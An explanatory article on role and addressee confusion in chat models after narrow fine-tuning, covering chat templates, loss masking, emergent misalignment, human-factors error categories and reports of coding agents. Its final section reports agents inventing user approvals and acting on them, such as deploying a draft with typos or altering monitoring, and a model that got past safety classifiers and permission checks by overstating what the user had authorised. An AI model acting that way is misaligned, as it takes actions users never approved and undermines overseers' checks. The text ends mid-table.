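# Role and addressee confusion in language models after narrow fine-tuning

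## How a chat model is told who is speaking, and what fine-tuning changes

Role and addressee confusion in language models is a group of errors in which a model writes as the wrong participant in a conversation or addresses the wrong party. A chat model such as the one behind ChatGPT writes as the assistant, which answers a user, follows instructions from whoever runs the service, and may call software tools. Developers teach the model this role during its main training. Companies and researchers often train the finished model further on examples of a single task, and afterwards it sometimes makes these errors.

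Suppose a retailer fine-tunes a chat model on old transcripts from its support desk. A customer writes that her parcel has not arrived and asks where it is. The model replies that it has been waiting since Monday, that nobody answers its emails, and that it would like its money back. The reply is fluent, on topic and in a tone that suits a support transcript, but it is what the customer would say. This is a role error, meaning an output or judgement that gets the speaker, addressee, format or source of a text wrong. The text the model receives as input helps explain how a capable model can make this error.

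### One string with labels in it

A language model only predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are the words and fragments of words into which software splits the text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used open-source library for running such models, describes a chat as another sequence of tokens for the model to continue.

Application programs store a conversation as a list of messages and give each message a role, which identifies the participant it belongs to. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) proposes a notation for the inputs of agent programs in which every message has exactly one role. System messages contain instructions and tool descriptions, user messages contain input from outside, assistant messages contain what the model has written so far, and tool messages contain the results of tool calls. A chat template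 is the fixed pattern of markers that turns this list into the single string the model reads.

The table below shows that conversion for a short exchange about the weather in Tokyo. Its layout comes from *ChatML vs Harmony*, an article on the developer site of Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud service. The last column matters only during training.

| Message | What the person sees | What stands in the string | Loss mask |
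|---|---|---|---|
| System | Nothing | A marker that opens the system's turn, the operator's instructions, a description of the weather function, an end-of-turn token | 0 |
| User | Her question about the weather in Tokyo | A marker that opens the user's turn, the question, an end-of-turn token | 0 |
| Tool call | Perhaps a note that the assistant is checking | A marker that opens the assistant's turn, the function's name and the city inside tool-call tags, an end-of-turn token | 1 on the call and its end-of-turn token |
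| Tool result | Nothing | A marker that opens the user's turn again, then 22 degrees, partly cloudy and 65 percent humidity inside tool-response tags, an end-of-turn token | 0 |
| Answer | A sentence with the temperature and the state of the sky | A marker that opens the assistant's turn, the sentence, an end-of-turn token | 1 on the sentence and its end-of-turn token |

The person sees a question and an answer, but the model reads five messages joined end to end, separated only by markers. A role tag is the marker that identifies whose text follows. In this layout, which goes back to OpenAI's Chat Markup Language (ChatML), the tag is a special token followed by the role's name as an ordinary word.

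To get an answer, the program adds the assistant's role tag to the end of the conversation. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training methods, that the model then writes the assistant's message until it generates the end-of-turn token, after which another participant takes a turn. Hugging Face warns that if the program leaves out the final assistant tag, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. A model that fails to generate its end-of-turn token can likewise go on to write another participant's turn. The template offers little protection. The one Lambert prints rejects any conversation in which user and assistant don't alternate, but it checks only the messages that go in, not what the model writes.

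The tokens that mark who is speaking vary from one model family to the next. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), a study that places the same text under different roles, records very different token sequences for the same role across families. Hugging Face compares two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B. Zephyr has a tag for every speaker. Mistral's own chat version puts an opening and a closing marker around the user's messages and gives the assistant no tag, so any text outside the markers is the assistant's. Each model learned its convention from training examples, and its performance drops sharply with the wrong markers.

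When a chat model uses tools, the user's tag often covers text that no user wrote, so the model has to tell the person from the program by other signs. In the table, the weather service's reply arrives under the user's tag, and only an inner pair of tags marks it as a tool response. The dataset in *Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools* (2025) gives tools their own sender name but puts the tool definitions in the user's messages.

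ChatML also has no field for the addressee, the party a message is meant for. Text inside tool-call tags goes to the scaffold, the program around the model that runs its tool calls, returns the results and labels the messages. Everything else in the assistant's visible turn goes to the user. In OpenAI's harmony format, each message can specify its author and recipient, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A further label, the channel, indicates who should see the message, with separate channels for reasoning, tool calls and answers to the user. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026), an attempt to reproduce these models' published scores, describes how the scaffold handles a tool call. The scaffold reads the tool's name from the recipient field, parses the arguments, runs the tool in an isolated container and appends the result as a message in the tool role.

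OpenAI also trained these models to rank the roles when instructions conflict, with the system at the top and tools at the bottom, so a model that mistakes one role for another may follow the wrong instruction. Even explicit fields can still be wrong. In the model card's example, the developer offers a weather function under one name and the model addresses its call to a slightly different one, presumably because of an editing slip.

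### Continuing any participant's turn

A chat model predicts the next token regardless of whose turn it is, so if the string ends with the tag that opens a user's turn, the model will write a user's message. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, did this with eleven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). They let each model answer a question, appended the user tag, and had the same model continue. A second language model then judged whether the result was a genuine follow-up, meaning one that reacts to something specific in the conversation. Its judgments agreed fairly well with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.726, where 1 is perfect agreement).

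All the models could write under the user's tag, but most wrote little that a user would write. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy within the Qwen3.5 family rose from about 41 percent for the smallest model to 96.8 percent for the largest. Yet five of the eight models in that family produced no genuine follow-up when they always chose the most likely next token. They typically repeated the original question word for word or continued as the assistant under the user's tag. The measure is strict, since it counts a new question as a failure and real users often ask new questions. Still, repeating one's own prompt word for word is hard to explain as ordinary user behaviour.

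Some of these models could still write as the user, though training had evidently weakened this ability more in some than in others. With more random sampling, the share of genuine follow-ups from the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from zero to 22 percent on GSM8K and from 1.5 to 35.9 percent on a set of hard science questions. The rate on GSM8K also rose sharply when Shekkizhar and colleagues cut off the end of the assistant's answer, which gave the user something to react to. One model, writing as the user, asked for the rest. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model stayed at 0.1 percent on GSM8K even with the most random sampling.

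Developers can also train a model to take the user's side of a conversation. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models to write like human users, who phrase requests loosely and reveal what they want gradually. Ordinary assistants instructed to play a user did this badly, and better assistants were worse at it. When the trained user models played the user in simulated coding and mathematics conversations, GPT-4o's score as the assistant fell from 74.6 to 57.4 percent. How convincingly a model plays either role thus depends a good deal on whose turns it was trained to produce.

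Before any chat training, a model can already produce a rough version of every role in a conversation. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) recall in *The Persona Selection Model* that researchers once obtained a usable assistant from a model with no chat training by placing fourteen sample conversations before the request. The model continued the document in the most probable way, which was with a helpful reply, because the assistant in the document was helpful. Chat training makes this behavior dependable. A small exercise from Lambert shows this change by training a one-billion-parameter base model on example answers written by people and printing its replies to a fixed set of prompts every fifty steps. At the start the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers, but a few hundred steps later it answers concisely and stops.

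### The loss mask

What turns a continuer of any turn into a speaker of one is largely a choice about which tokens count. During training the model reads an example conversation and assigns a probability to each token given everything before it. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it, and $m_t$ is the loss mask, which is 1 on the assistant's tokens and 0 elsewhere. An assistant token adds about 0.7 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of one in a hundred. All other tokens add nothing, however badly the model predicted them.

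In the Tokyo example, the number 22 occurs twice. In the tool result it has a mask of 0, so the model isn't trained to make up temperature readings. In the answer it has a mask of 1, and the easiest way to predict it is to copy it from the tool result. The model isn't trained to produce masked text, but it still learns to use it as context. For example, it learns that a question about weather calls for the weather function, that a result between tool-response tags should be reported, and that an instruction in the system message applies to everything after it.

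The mask should also be 1 on the assistant's end-of-turn token, so that the model learns to stop. For longer conversations, Lambert describes two common arrangements. Some developers train on every assistant turn and mask only what the other participants wrote. Others train only on the last assistant turn and treat the assistant's earlier replies as context.

The mask selects the tokens whose predictions are graded in training, but the errors on those tokens adjust weights that process every token in the string. A zero in the mask therefore keeps the user's words from serving as a target without preventing changes in how the network processes them. When the model learns to answer a customer differently, part of the adjustment may well be in how it processes the customer's message, since the answer depends on that processing.

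### Further training on a narrow task

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers token by token, using the loss above. Apart from the mask, this is the same loss as in the original training on raw text, but the steps are much smaller. For OLMo 2, an open model, Lambert gives a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in the original training and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. SFT shows the model what to write at each point but includes no examples of what to avoid.

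Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The loss is $-\log \sigma(s_c - s_r)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. An answer's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. When both become less likely, the loss doesn't determine which other answers become more likely.

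Either method can change all of a model's weights or train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original ones stay fixed. For a weight matrix $W$, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, so the model uses $W + cBA$, where $c$ is a scaling constant. The number of columns in $B$, called the adapter's rank, limits how complex the change can be. Adapters are popular largely because training them takes less memory than training all the weights. An adapter can affect how the model handles any part of the conversation, because the model applies the altered matrix to the system message and the tool result as well as the answer.

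Narrow fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on examples of one task or one kind of answer. In a typical case, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) trained eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets, using rank-32 LoRA adapters and one pass through the data, with the loss computed only on the assistant's response. A model trained this way is usually expected to get better or worse at its task and otherwise stay much the same.

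Emergent misalignment is a conspicuous failure of that expectation. It is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain, as when a model trained to write insecure code recommends violence to people who asked about something else. Domingues and colleagues count only behaviour in which both the prompt and the harmful content lie outside the training domain, so a model trained on bad medical advice that gives more bad medical advice does not qualify. They also exclude mere loss of ability. For twelve of their datasets, they trained control models on the same prompts with harmless answers. These controls showed almost none of the effect, so the harm came from the assistant's answers in training, not from the prompts and format alone.

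### Role, persona and the reach of training

Results of this kind concern the assistant's character, which is separate from its role. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics that persist across one speaker's texts, such as traits, values and style. A chat model's persona is the character it enacts when it speaks, and the same role can have many personas. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal state of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, during a conversation with a simulated user in distress. It found that the model's persona drifted away from the usual helpful assistant as the conversation went on. The model's role did not change, because every reply still appeared under the assistant's tag and answered the user. If the model had started writing the user's next message, it would have left the role, even if the wording was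 kind and assistant-like.

A model's ability to track whose turn it is and the character it adopts can each change without the other, and a wrong-sounding reply does not always show which has changed. The retailer's model from the opening example might have lost track of whose turn it was, or it might have kept track but taken on the character of an aggrieved customer. The reply would look the same in either case.

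Fine-tuning might teach a behaviour tied to the assistant's turn, or it might change the whole model. The masked loss suggests the first, since every token it counts comes after an assistant tag, and a model could in principle learn to behave differently only there. Marks and colleagues give a psychological version of this, in which a model learns to simulate many characters from raw text and chat training refines one of them, the Assistant. Each further example is then evidence about what sort of person the Assistant is. Someone who inserts vulnerabilities into code unasked is probably malicious in other ways too, so training on such code makes the Assistant malicious in general. If that is right, the change would spread across many topics but could still leave the user's turns unaffected, because the user is a different character. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this explanation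 is.

Because the same weights process every turn, training a model on the assistant's turns can also change how it processes the user's. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen models with LoRA adapters on narrow datasets and put no loss on the user's turns. They then compared the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each token, on the prompt tokens before and after training. The activations had shifted even though the model was not trained to predict those tokens, and the shifts were in similar directions for the training prompts and for unrelated test prompts.

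Narrow fine-tuning changes how a model processes the user's text. It is less clear whether it changes what the model would write as the user. The activation at the last token of a prompt carries much of the information about the model's upcoming answer, so a shift there may reflect little more than the new answer. A more direct test is to have the fine-tuned model write under another participant's tag. Shekkizhar and colleagues found a first sign of an effect this way: training on assistant turns alone made a small Qwen model produce more genuine follow-ups as the user.

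## Sorting role errors with categories from human factors

A model that writes as the customer and a model that sends the customer's question to a search engine have both made a role error, but the two errors probably need different fixes. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and why that work goes wrong, have sorted similar human errors into categories since the early 1980s. Those categories offer a starting point for sorting model errors.

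### Slips, habits and lookalikes

In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), the psychologist Donald Norman examined about 1,000 slips, or incidents in which people did something they had not intended. To explain them, he proposed that an intention such as driving home activates a set of learned routines, each of which starts when the situation matches its conditions closely enough. Because the match need not be exact, skilled people can act without thinking about every step, but sometimes the wrong routine starts.

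In a mode error, someone misjudges the situation and does what would be right in a different one. Norman took the name from text editors with one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, typing "edit" in command mode deleted the whole manuscript and made the deletion impossible to undo. A typist who did this pressed the keys she intended but was wrong about what the editor would do with them.

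In a capture error, a habit takes over from a less familiar action that resembles it. Norman's example comes from William James, who described absent-minded people going to the bedroom to dress for dinner, taking off one garment after another and getting into bed. The habit of going to bed takes over because it begins with the same movements as dressing for dinner.

In a description error, a person performs the right action on the wrong object because their idea of the intended object was too vague to distinguish it from others. One of Norman's examples is putting the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup with an opening of the same size.

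The categories overlap. Norman classified a man's slip of picking up his ringing office phone and bellowing "Come in" as a mode error, but added that a capture error could also explain it. He thought most slips have several causes. He also declined to give percentages because observers are selective about which slips they write down.

### Losing track of the mode

The editor in Norman's example changed mode only when its user told it to. Aircraft automation can also change mode by itself, for instance on reaching a preset altitude. Sarter and Woods, in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), therefore added the concept of mode awareness, a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate what an automated system does. They illustrated the loss of mode awareness with an airliner crash at Bangalore. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude when the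 pilot selected a lower one, the selection also switched the autopilot into a mode that idles the engines. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact.

Sarter and Woods also had twenty airline pilots fly a simulated mission that included an aborted takeoff. Sixty-five percent did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the thrust, and only four pilots handled the automation entirely correctly. Some could describe the active modes afterwards but had not used that knowledge when they needed it. A model might similarly name the current speaker correctly when asked and still write as the wrong one, so asking it who is speaking cannot replace examining its outputs.

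Asaf Degani, a human factors researcher, looked for the source of such errors in the machine's design. Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (1995), define a mode as a way that a system behaves. They trace mode problems to difficulty in identifying the current mode, understanding how the system behaves in it, and predicting the next change. Andre and Degani, in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (1997), apply a framework called Ofan, which represents the environment, the person's task, the controls, the displays and the machine as five linked sets of states.

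Their main example happened to Degani himself. He set his car's cruise control to 40 miles per hour on a rainy night, later accelerated to 60 with the pedal, and forgot about the setting. Ten miles later, he let the car slow down on an exit ramp. When it dropped just below 40, the cruise control took over again, and he lost control of the car as it sped into an empty intersection. The switches looked the same whether the system was merely on or was holding a stored speed and waiting to resume. Even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not have told these states apart without remembering what he had done earlier. Andre and Degani conclude that the display should show the current mode so that drivers don't have to rely on memory.

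### Carrying the categories over to models

No published work appears to apply Norman's three categories to a language model's own errors, so the mapping is a proposal. The closest uses of this vocabulary concern people. *A New Era in Human Factors Engineering* (2024) discusses slips by the users of large models, and *HelpMeOut* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor household tasks, labels people's errors with terms such as substitution and capture. Taxonomies of agent failures focus on other distinctions. For example, *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) divides failures into reasoning, control flow and action, and has no category for a wrong speaker or addressee.

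Speaking as the user corresponds to a mode error, because the words would be right if it were the user's turn. *Under the Surface* (2024), a study of text generated by language models, describes a similar error called role flipping, in which two models in conversation sometimes swap their assigned roles. It lists this among the most common errors in such conversations. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of agents' hallucinations, notes that an agent may invent a reply from an absent user and carry on as if the reply were real. It suggests that the likely cause is training on open-ended chat.

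When a model uses an agent format in an ordinary chat, the error looks more like capture. A model trained on thousands of examples in one layout may produce that layout whenever a conversation starts to resemble them. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests a related weakness by giving models instructions that conflict with conventions from their training. Some of its questions imitate famous puzzles, such as the one about chickens and rabbits in a cage, to test whether a model applies the standard solution where it doesn't fit.

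James's absent-minded diners also suggest how to tell capture from a mode error. They began correctly and went wrong where the two routines diverged. A reply that opens as normal conversation and switches to an agent's format after a phrase common to both would fit capture. If the format is wrong from the first token, a mode error is more plausible, though neither pattern would prove the cause.

A question sent to a tool when only the user can answer it resembles a description error, because the agent is right to ask but asks the wrong recipient. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar misdirection, in which agents enter their internal thoughts or system instructions as search queries. In *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual agents, 24.6 percent of 400 inspected failures involved editing a file with a name similar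 to the right one, such as last year's budget. *WorldBench* calls this "distractor capture", but in Norman's terms it is a description error.

### Four questions about an output

Norman's categories are hypotheses about causes, but a transcript shows only the result. Bolton's *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (2017) describes the two leading ways to classify human error, which are by how an act visibly departs from the plan (its phenotype) and by why it happened (its genotype). *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a paper on spreadsheet errors, raises doubts about whether taxonomies of causes work on finished spreadsheets, because classifying an error often requires hearing the person think aloud. A model's output poses the same difficulty, so it makes sense to record what is visible first and then add any of Norman's labels as a guess.

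Four questions cover the visible part:

1. Who is speaking? If the model writes as a participant other than the assistant, it makes a speaker error.
2. To whom? If it speaks as the assistant but directs its words to the wrong party, it makes an addressee error.
3. In what format? If it uses markers or structures that belong to another channel, such as tool-call syntax in an answer to a person, it makes a format error.
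4. Whom does the model credit with earlier text? If it misjudges who wrote something already in the conversation, it makes an attribution error.

The table applies these questions to six invented outputs.

| Situation and output | Who speaks | To whom | Format | Credit for earlier text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks for train times. The model lists them and adds, in the same turn, "Great, and is there one back on Sunday?" | The assistant, then the user | The user, then the assistant | Ordinary prose | Not shown | Speaker error, perhaps a mode error |
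| A user asks what to cook. The model divides its reply into a thought, an action and a final answer, which is lentil soup. | The assistant | The user | An agent program's layout | Not shown | Format error, perhaps capture |
| A user wants to close one of her two accounts. The model sends a web search tool the query "Which account do you want to close?" | The assistant | The search tool | A valid tool call | Not shown | Addressee error, perhaps a description error |
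| The model itself chose 2019 prices for a budget. When the user asks why they are so old, it replies, "You told me to use 2019 prices." | The assistant | The user | Ordinary prose | The user, wrongly | Attribution error |
| A trainee asks the model to play an angry customer. It writes, "I've been waiting since Monday and I want my money back." | The assistant, in a persona the user requested | The user | Ordinary prose | Not shown | No error |
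| A user of a coding program reports a crash. The model writes, "Run the tests again and show me the output." | Unclear | Unclear | Ordinary prose | Not shown | Unclear |

The role-play reply uses almost the same words as the reply from the retailer's faulty model in the opening example, but here the user asked for them. An automatic search for sentences that sound like a customer would flag both replies, so anyone categorizing outputs needs the whole input, including the system message and the list of tools.

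The coding program's output has three possible readings. The assistant may be asking the user to run the tests, which is a good reply. It may be trying to instruct a tool in prose, or it may be writing the user's next request to the assistant. If the tool list shows that the model can run the tests itself, and the user cannot, the first reading is unlikely. Otherwise, a coder should record the output as unclear and note the possible readings, since a forced choice would count some ordinary requests as errors. Having two people code the same outputs independently would show how often outputs are unclear.

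Attribution errors have no counterpart among Norman's three categories, but they resemble failures of what psychologists call reality monitoring, the ability to tell whether a memory comes from something perceived or imagined. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), tested this ability in six models with pairs of words. Sometimes the user supplied both words, and sometimes the model made up the second. When the question about a word's source came within the same short trial, the models recognised every word they had made up. When it came after a block of pairs, and the models got no feedback, they correctly identified the source of 76 percent of the user's words but only 38 percent of their own.

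The models credited the user with about 62 percent of their own words and 76 percent of the words the user had supplied. Guessing between the two sources would give 50 percent in both cases. The models could distinguish the sources slightly, but they were heavily biased towards crediting the user. They had no narrow fine-tuning, so a study of fine-tuned models needs the original model's attribution errors as a baseline.

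Recalling the source of single words is an artificial task, and attribution errors in real conversations can be subtler. In *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026), Bensen describes a long session writing a document with a model. He asked whether "we" were sneaking a different section into the methodology, and the model replied that "you've been sneaking" theory into it. Both had contributed to the problem, but the model attributed it only to him. The example comes from Bensen's own sessions and he was the only coder, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

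### Where the analogy breaks down

Norman's later paper, *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983), defines slips as cases where the intention was proper but the result did not conform to it. With people, there is often independent evidence of the intention, because they can report what they had in mind and often catch themselves halfway. A fine-tuned model may have no intention separate from its output. If training has made a customer's complaint the most probable start of a reply, a model that produces one is not departing from a plan of its own, though the complaint is still an error by the standards of the retailer and the customer.

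When a model writes out its reasoning before acting, that reasoning is partial evidence of what it intended. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, a second language model compares an agent's stated intent with its next tool call. If the agent writes that it will ask the user but sends the question to the search tool, the error looks much like a slip. If it writes that it will search the web for the user's preference, the plan itself is wrong, which human factors researchers call a mistake. However, the same network generates the stated reasoning, which may not determine the next step.

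*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) warns that psychological terms for models' failures can obscure the mechanisms behind them. This is a fair objection to treating the label "capture error" as an explanation of an output. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) offers a workable compromise. It sorts agents' "cognitive errors" by the function that failed, but treats them as observable flaws that suggest hypotheses, without implying a human-like mental state.

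A mode error also normally involves a separate machine. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, describes the error as requiring both a user who loses track of the configuration and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes. This partly applies to language models, because the scaffold has its own state. It labels the model's next words as the assistant's, whatever they are, and if they contain tool-call tags, it tries to run the call.

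A model infers the mode from text that includes its own output. Once it has written one sentence as the customer, that sentence is a sign that a customer is speaking, which makes more such sentences likely. In contrast, a pilot's mistaken belief that the automatic throttle is off does not change the throttle's setting.

### Remedies that carry over

Degani, Heymann and colleagues, in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (2000), distinguish two reasons why an operator cannot predict a machine's behavior. The display may lack necessary information, or the operator may misunderstand how the machine works. In the second case, a correct display does not help, because the operator does not connect what it shows with what the machine will do.

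For a language model, a missing assistant tag is a display problem, and restoring the tag should fix it. A fine-tuned model that makes role errors with every tag in place has more likely learned to use the tags differently, and adding more tags may do little. Better markers are still worth having where the existing ones are ambiguous. ChatML often puts the user tag on tool results, so the same tag can mark a user's message or a tool's output, much as the switches in Degani's car looked the same in two different states. A separate tool tag and an explicit recipient field, as in OpenAI's harmony format, show the mode more clearly.

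*Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, from the textbook *Designing with the Mind in Mind*, lists Norman's design rules, which match remedies to errors. The remedy for mode errors is better feedback, for description errors a better system configuration, and for capture errors command sequences that do not overlap. For a model, a better configuration could mean giving tools clearly different names and providing a distinct way to ask the user a question. Avoiding overlap could mean starting every agent conversation in the training data with a system message that never appears in ordinary chat. These extrapolations are reasonable but need testing on models.

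Designers can also block actions in the wrong mode, which human factors researchers call a forcing function. Sarter and Woods note that this works only if each intention has a single legal action or the system can infer what the user intends. Otherwise the system has to question almost every action and will interrupt at the wrong times. A scaffold can avoid this problem when the error is visible in the format. For example, it can stop generation as soon as the model writes another participant's role tag, reject tool calls in a chat without tools, and refuse messages to recipients that do not exist. It cannot use the format to block a model from writing a customer's complaint in plain prose, because the same sentence is correct in a role-play.

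Some remedies from human factors depend on human abilities. Sarter and Woods suggest signalling mode changes by sound or touch because a pilot's eyes are often busy, but a text model receives everything as tokens in one string. They also recommend training pilots to apply their knowledge of modes when under pressure. The equivalent for a model is more fine-tuning, which can itself introduce role errors. Norman argues that people catch many of their own slips because the part of them that monitors an action is separate from the part that performs it. A developer can add a second model to check each reply before anyone sees it, but that model must also work out from the text who is speaking, and it may get that wrong too.

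## Reports from deployed assistants

In 2026, several users of Claude Code reported that it had written messages in their name and then acted on them. Claude Code lets Anthropic's Claude models edit files and run commands on a user's computer, so a model can act directly on an instruction it invented.

### Messages the user never sent

*The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes two cases from late January. Dwyer had been running Claude Code for months with its permission checks switched off, and it could publish his websites. In one case, he asked it to open a preview of an article he was writing and list the five worst typos or errors. It found five bad ones, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the draft with the typos in it. When Dwyer asked whether it had really done that, it replied, "Ha, no that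 was your message!" It then fixed the errors and published the article again.

Dwyer's other case did no damage. Claude Code had failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again for the missing routes. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, thanking itself for the results, picking out a good fare from Amsterdam to Johannesburg and promising to check the other routes by hand on another site.

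In *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, Edward James Young describes behaviour he and a colleague saw while Claude Code was monitoring training runs in a loop with no user present. At some point between checks, it would send itself a message that began with "Human:" and act on it. Some of these messages asked it to change how it monitored the runs, and it did. One of Young's two examples comes from Claude Opus 4.6 and the other from its successor, Opus 4.7.

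A commenter under Young's post had a similar experience with Opus 4.6 at the end of March. The model asked whether it should commit its work (save it to the project's history) and update Claude Code's file of standing instructions for the project. An automatic notice then arrived that a background agent had finished an experiment, followed by a message agreeing to both proposals and adding a new default setting for the instructions file. The model had already read a file when the user interrupted and said that he hadn't typed that message. The model replied that this was strange, that it would disregard the message and that it had changed nothing.

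Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, reports two more cases from other users. In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", an order to get rid of a machine with an expensive Nvidia processor, and then claimed the user had written it. In the other, Claude wrote a question about whether to commit its progress and then treated the question as the user's approval.

Another company's coding editor, which was running Opus 4.7, produced a similar error in late May. The agent had offered its user options A, B and C. Before he chose, a block of text appeared that began with "Human:", a date and time, and the editor's own tags for a user's query. The block contained the Chinese words for "I choose B", and the agent carried on as if he had sent them. By June there was also a bug report about Opus 4.8. According to its title, as cited on the independent page *Why does Claude Code's Opus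 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), the model makes up tool output "and even a user instruction" when part of a batch of parallel tool calls is cancelled or seems to return nothing. The page sells a handbook on such failures.

In three of these cases (the flights, the commit and the editor), the invented message answered a question the model had just asked, so a reply from the user was the most likely text to come next. In the commit case, the notice from the background agent may have made the error more likely, because it gave the model a new turn before the user had replied.

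### Writing the message and crediting it

A model makes a speaker error when it writes the user's message, and an attribution error when it later attributes that message to the user. The two errors can occur separately. Dwyer's typo case seems to contain both. The flight case shows only a speaker error, because Dwyer doesn't report asking the model who had written the reply.

In the commit case, the model stopped attributing the message to the user as soon as the user said it wasn't theirs. This is weaker evidence of a correct memory than it seems, because the model only had to agree with what the user had just said. Dwyer instead asked the model a question without supplying the answer, and it answered confidently but wrongly.

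A model can also misattribute text when nobody has written under a false name. A user of a search company's assistant complained that Claude 3.7 would run a web search and then insist in later replies that he was "showing" it the results. He said the problem had gone away for a while and then returned, which sounds more like a change in the application than in the model. If the application put search results under the user's tag, as chat templates often do with tool results, the model's attribution matched the labels in its input.

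The second error is easier to explain than how the invented instruction got into the conversation. Ranjan and colleagues found a bias towards crediting the user, so a model will probably attribute the instruction to the user once it is there.

Another commenter under Young's post worried about the implications for reward hacking, which is when a model passes a test without doing the work the test is for. Models sometimes do this, although it normally conflicts with following instructions. If a model can invent a user who says it's fine to skip a test, that conflict disappears. No report shows a model inventing permission for that purpose, but testing has found a milder, related problem. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on those two models, notes that Mythos 5.1 sometimes got around safety classifiers or broken permission checks by overstating what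 the user had authorised.

### Scaffold or model

Dwyer blames the scaffold, Claude Code, which he thinks somehow labels the model's internal reasoning as a message from the user. This would explain the model's confidence. If he is right, the scaffold made the attribution error, and the model was correctly reading a false label when it told him "that was your message."

This account does not easily explain the wording of the messages. A promise to check a travel site by hand does not read like a model's reasoning about a flight search. Dwyer also suspected that Claude Code had begun using more subagents, separate copies of the model that handle parts of a task. "Please deploy" could be an instruction to a subagent that ended up in the wrong conversation, but the travel message could hardly be one. Some model wrote that message in a user's voice, however the scaffold then labeled it.

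Dwyer later reported doubts about his explanation. Readers had told him of similar errors with other programs and other models, including on ChatGPT's website, and unrelated programs would be unlikely to share one bug. Some had noticed that the errors tend to occur when a conversation approaches the model's context limit, which also suggests that the model is the cause. Dwyer saw the error several times in one day and then not again for months, which is consistent with either explanation.

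An intermittent fault can still come from the scaffold. Anthropic has described a fault in Claude Code from spring 2026 that kept dropping the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools, all of which look like weaknesses of a model. The fault got past several code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic's engineers at first had trouble reproducing it.

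Developers have confirmed errors in both the software and the model. The maker of the coding editor traced the user's complaint to two faults. First, the editor was adding an instruction to the conversation to continue an interrupted reply, even when the reply was complete. Second, the model was repeating the tags that the editor wraps around a user's message, and the editor failed to neutralise them, so the model's text could pass for a real user message. The company later said that new versions had made the first fault much rarer, but that it was still tracking the fake user messages.

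Anthropic has changed Claude Code to address similar problems. One change corrected a labelling error in the program, which treated scheduled tasks and automatic triggers as keyboard input and so let them approve a pending action. Another added a line to background-task notices saying that no human input has occurred, to stop the model from acting on approvals it has made up. The commit case closely matches the problem behind this second change, because the invented approval came straight after such a notice.

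The labels available to a scaffold also matter. Syraxius, in *[Bugfix][Anthropic] Normalize Claude Code system messages*, proposes a fix to vLLM, an open-source program for running models. Newer versions of Claude Code had started sending system messages mid-conversation, and vLLM rejected them because it accepted only user and assistant messages there. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, its report on the model's testing, describes these messages as a new feature. Earlier scaffolds may therefore have had little choice but to put their own notices under the user's tag, where they are hard to tell from a person's words.

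One commenter under Young's post suspected a third explanation, that Anthropic had trained the model to predict users' messages as well as its own. Another replied that any base model can do this, and blamed a failure of the tags. The two ideas are compatible, since training on users' text could make the model less likely to stop where the user's turn begins.

Researchers could resolve much of the uncertainty about these reports with the raw token record, which contains the exact string the model received and everything it generated, with the role tags in place. The reports instead include screenshots and transcripts, which show what the program displayed.

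| Explanation | What the raw record would show |
|---|---|
| The scaffold mislabels text | The words first appear in a model's output, perhaps a subagent's, and later in the input under the user's tag |
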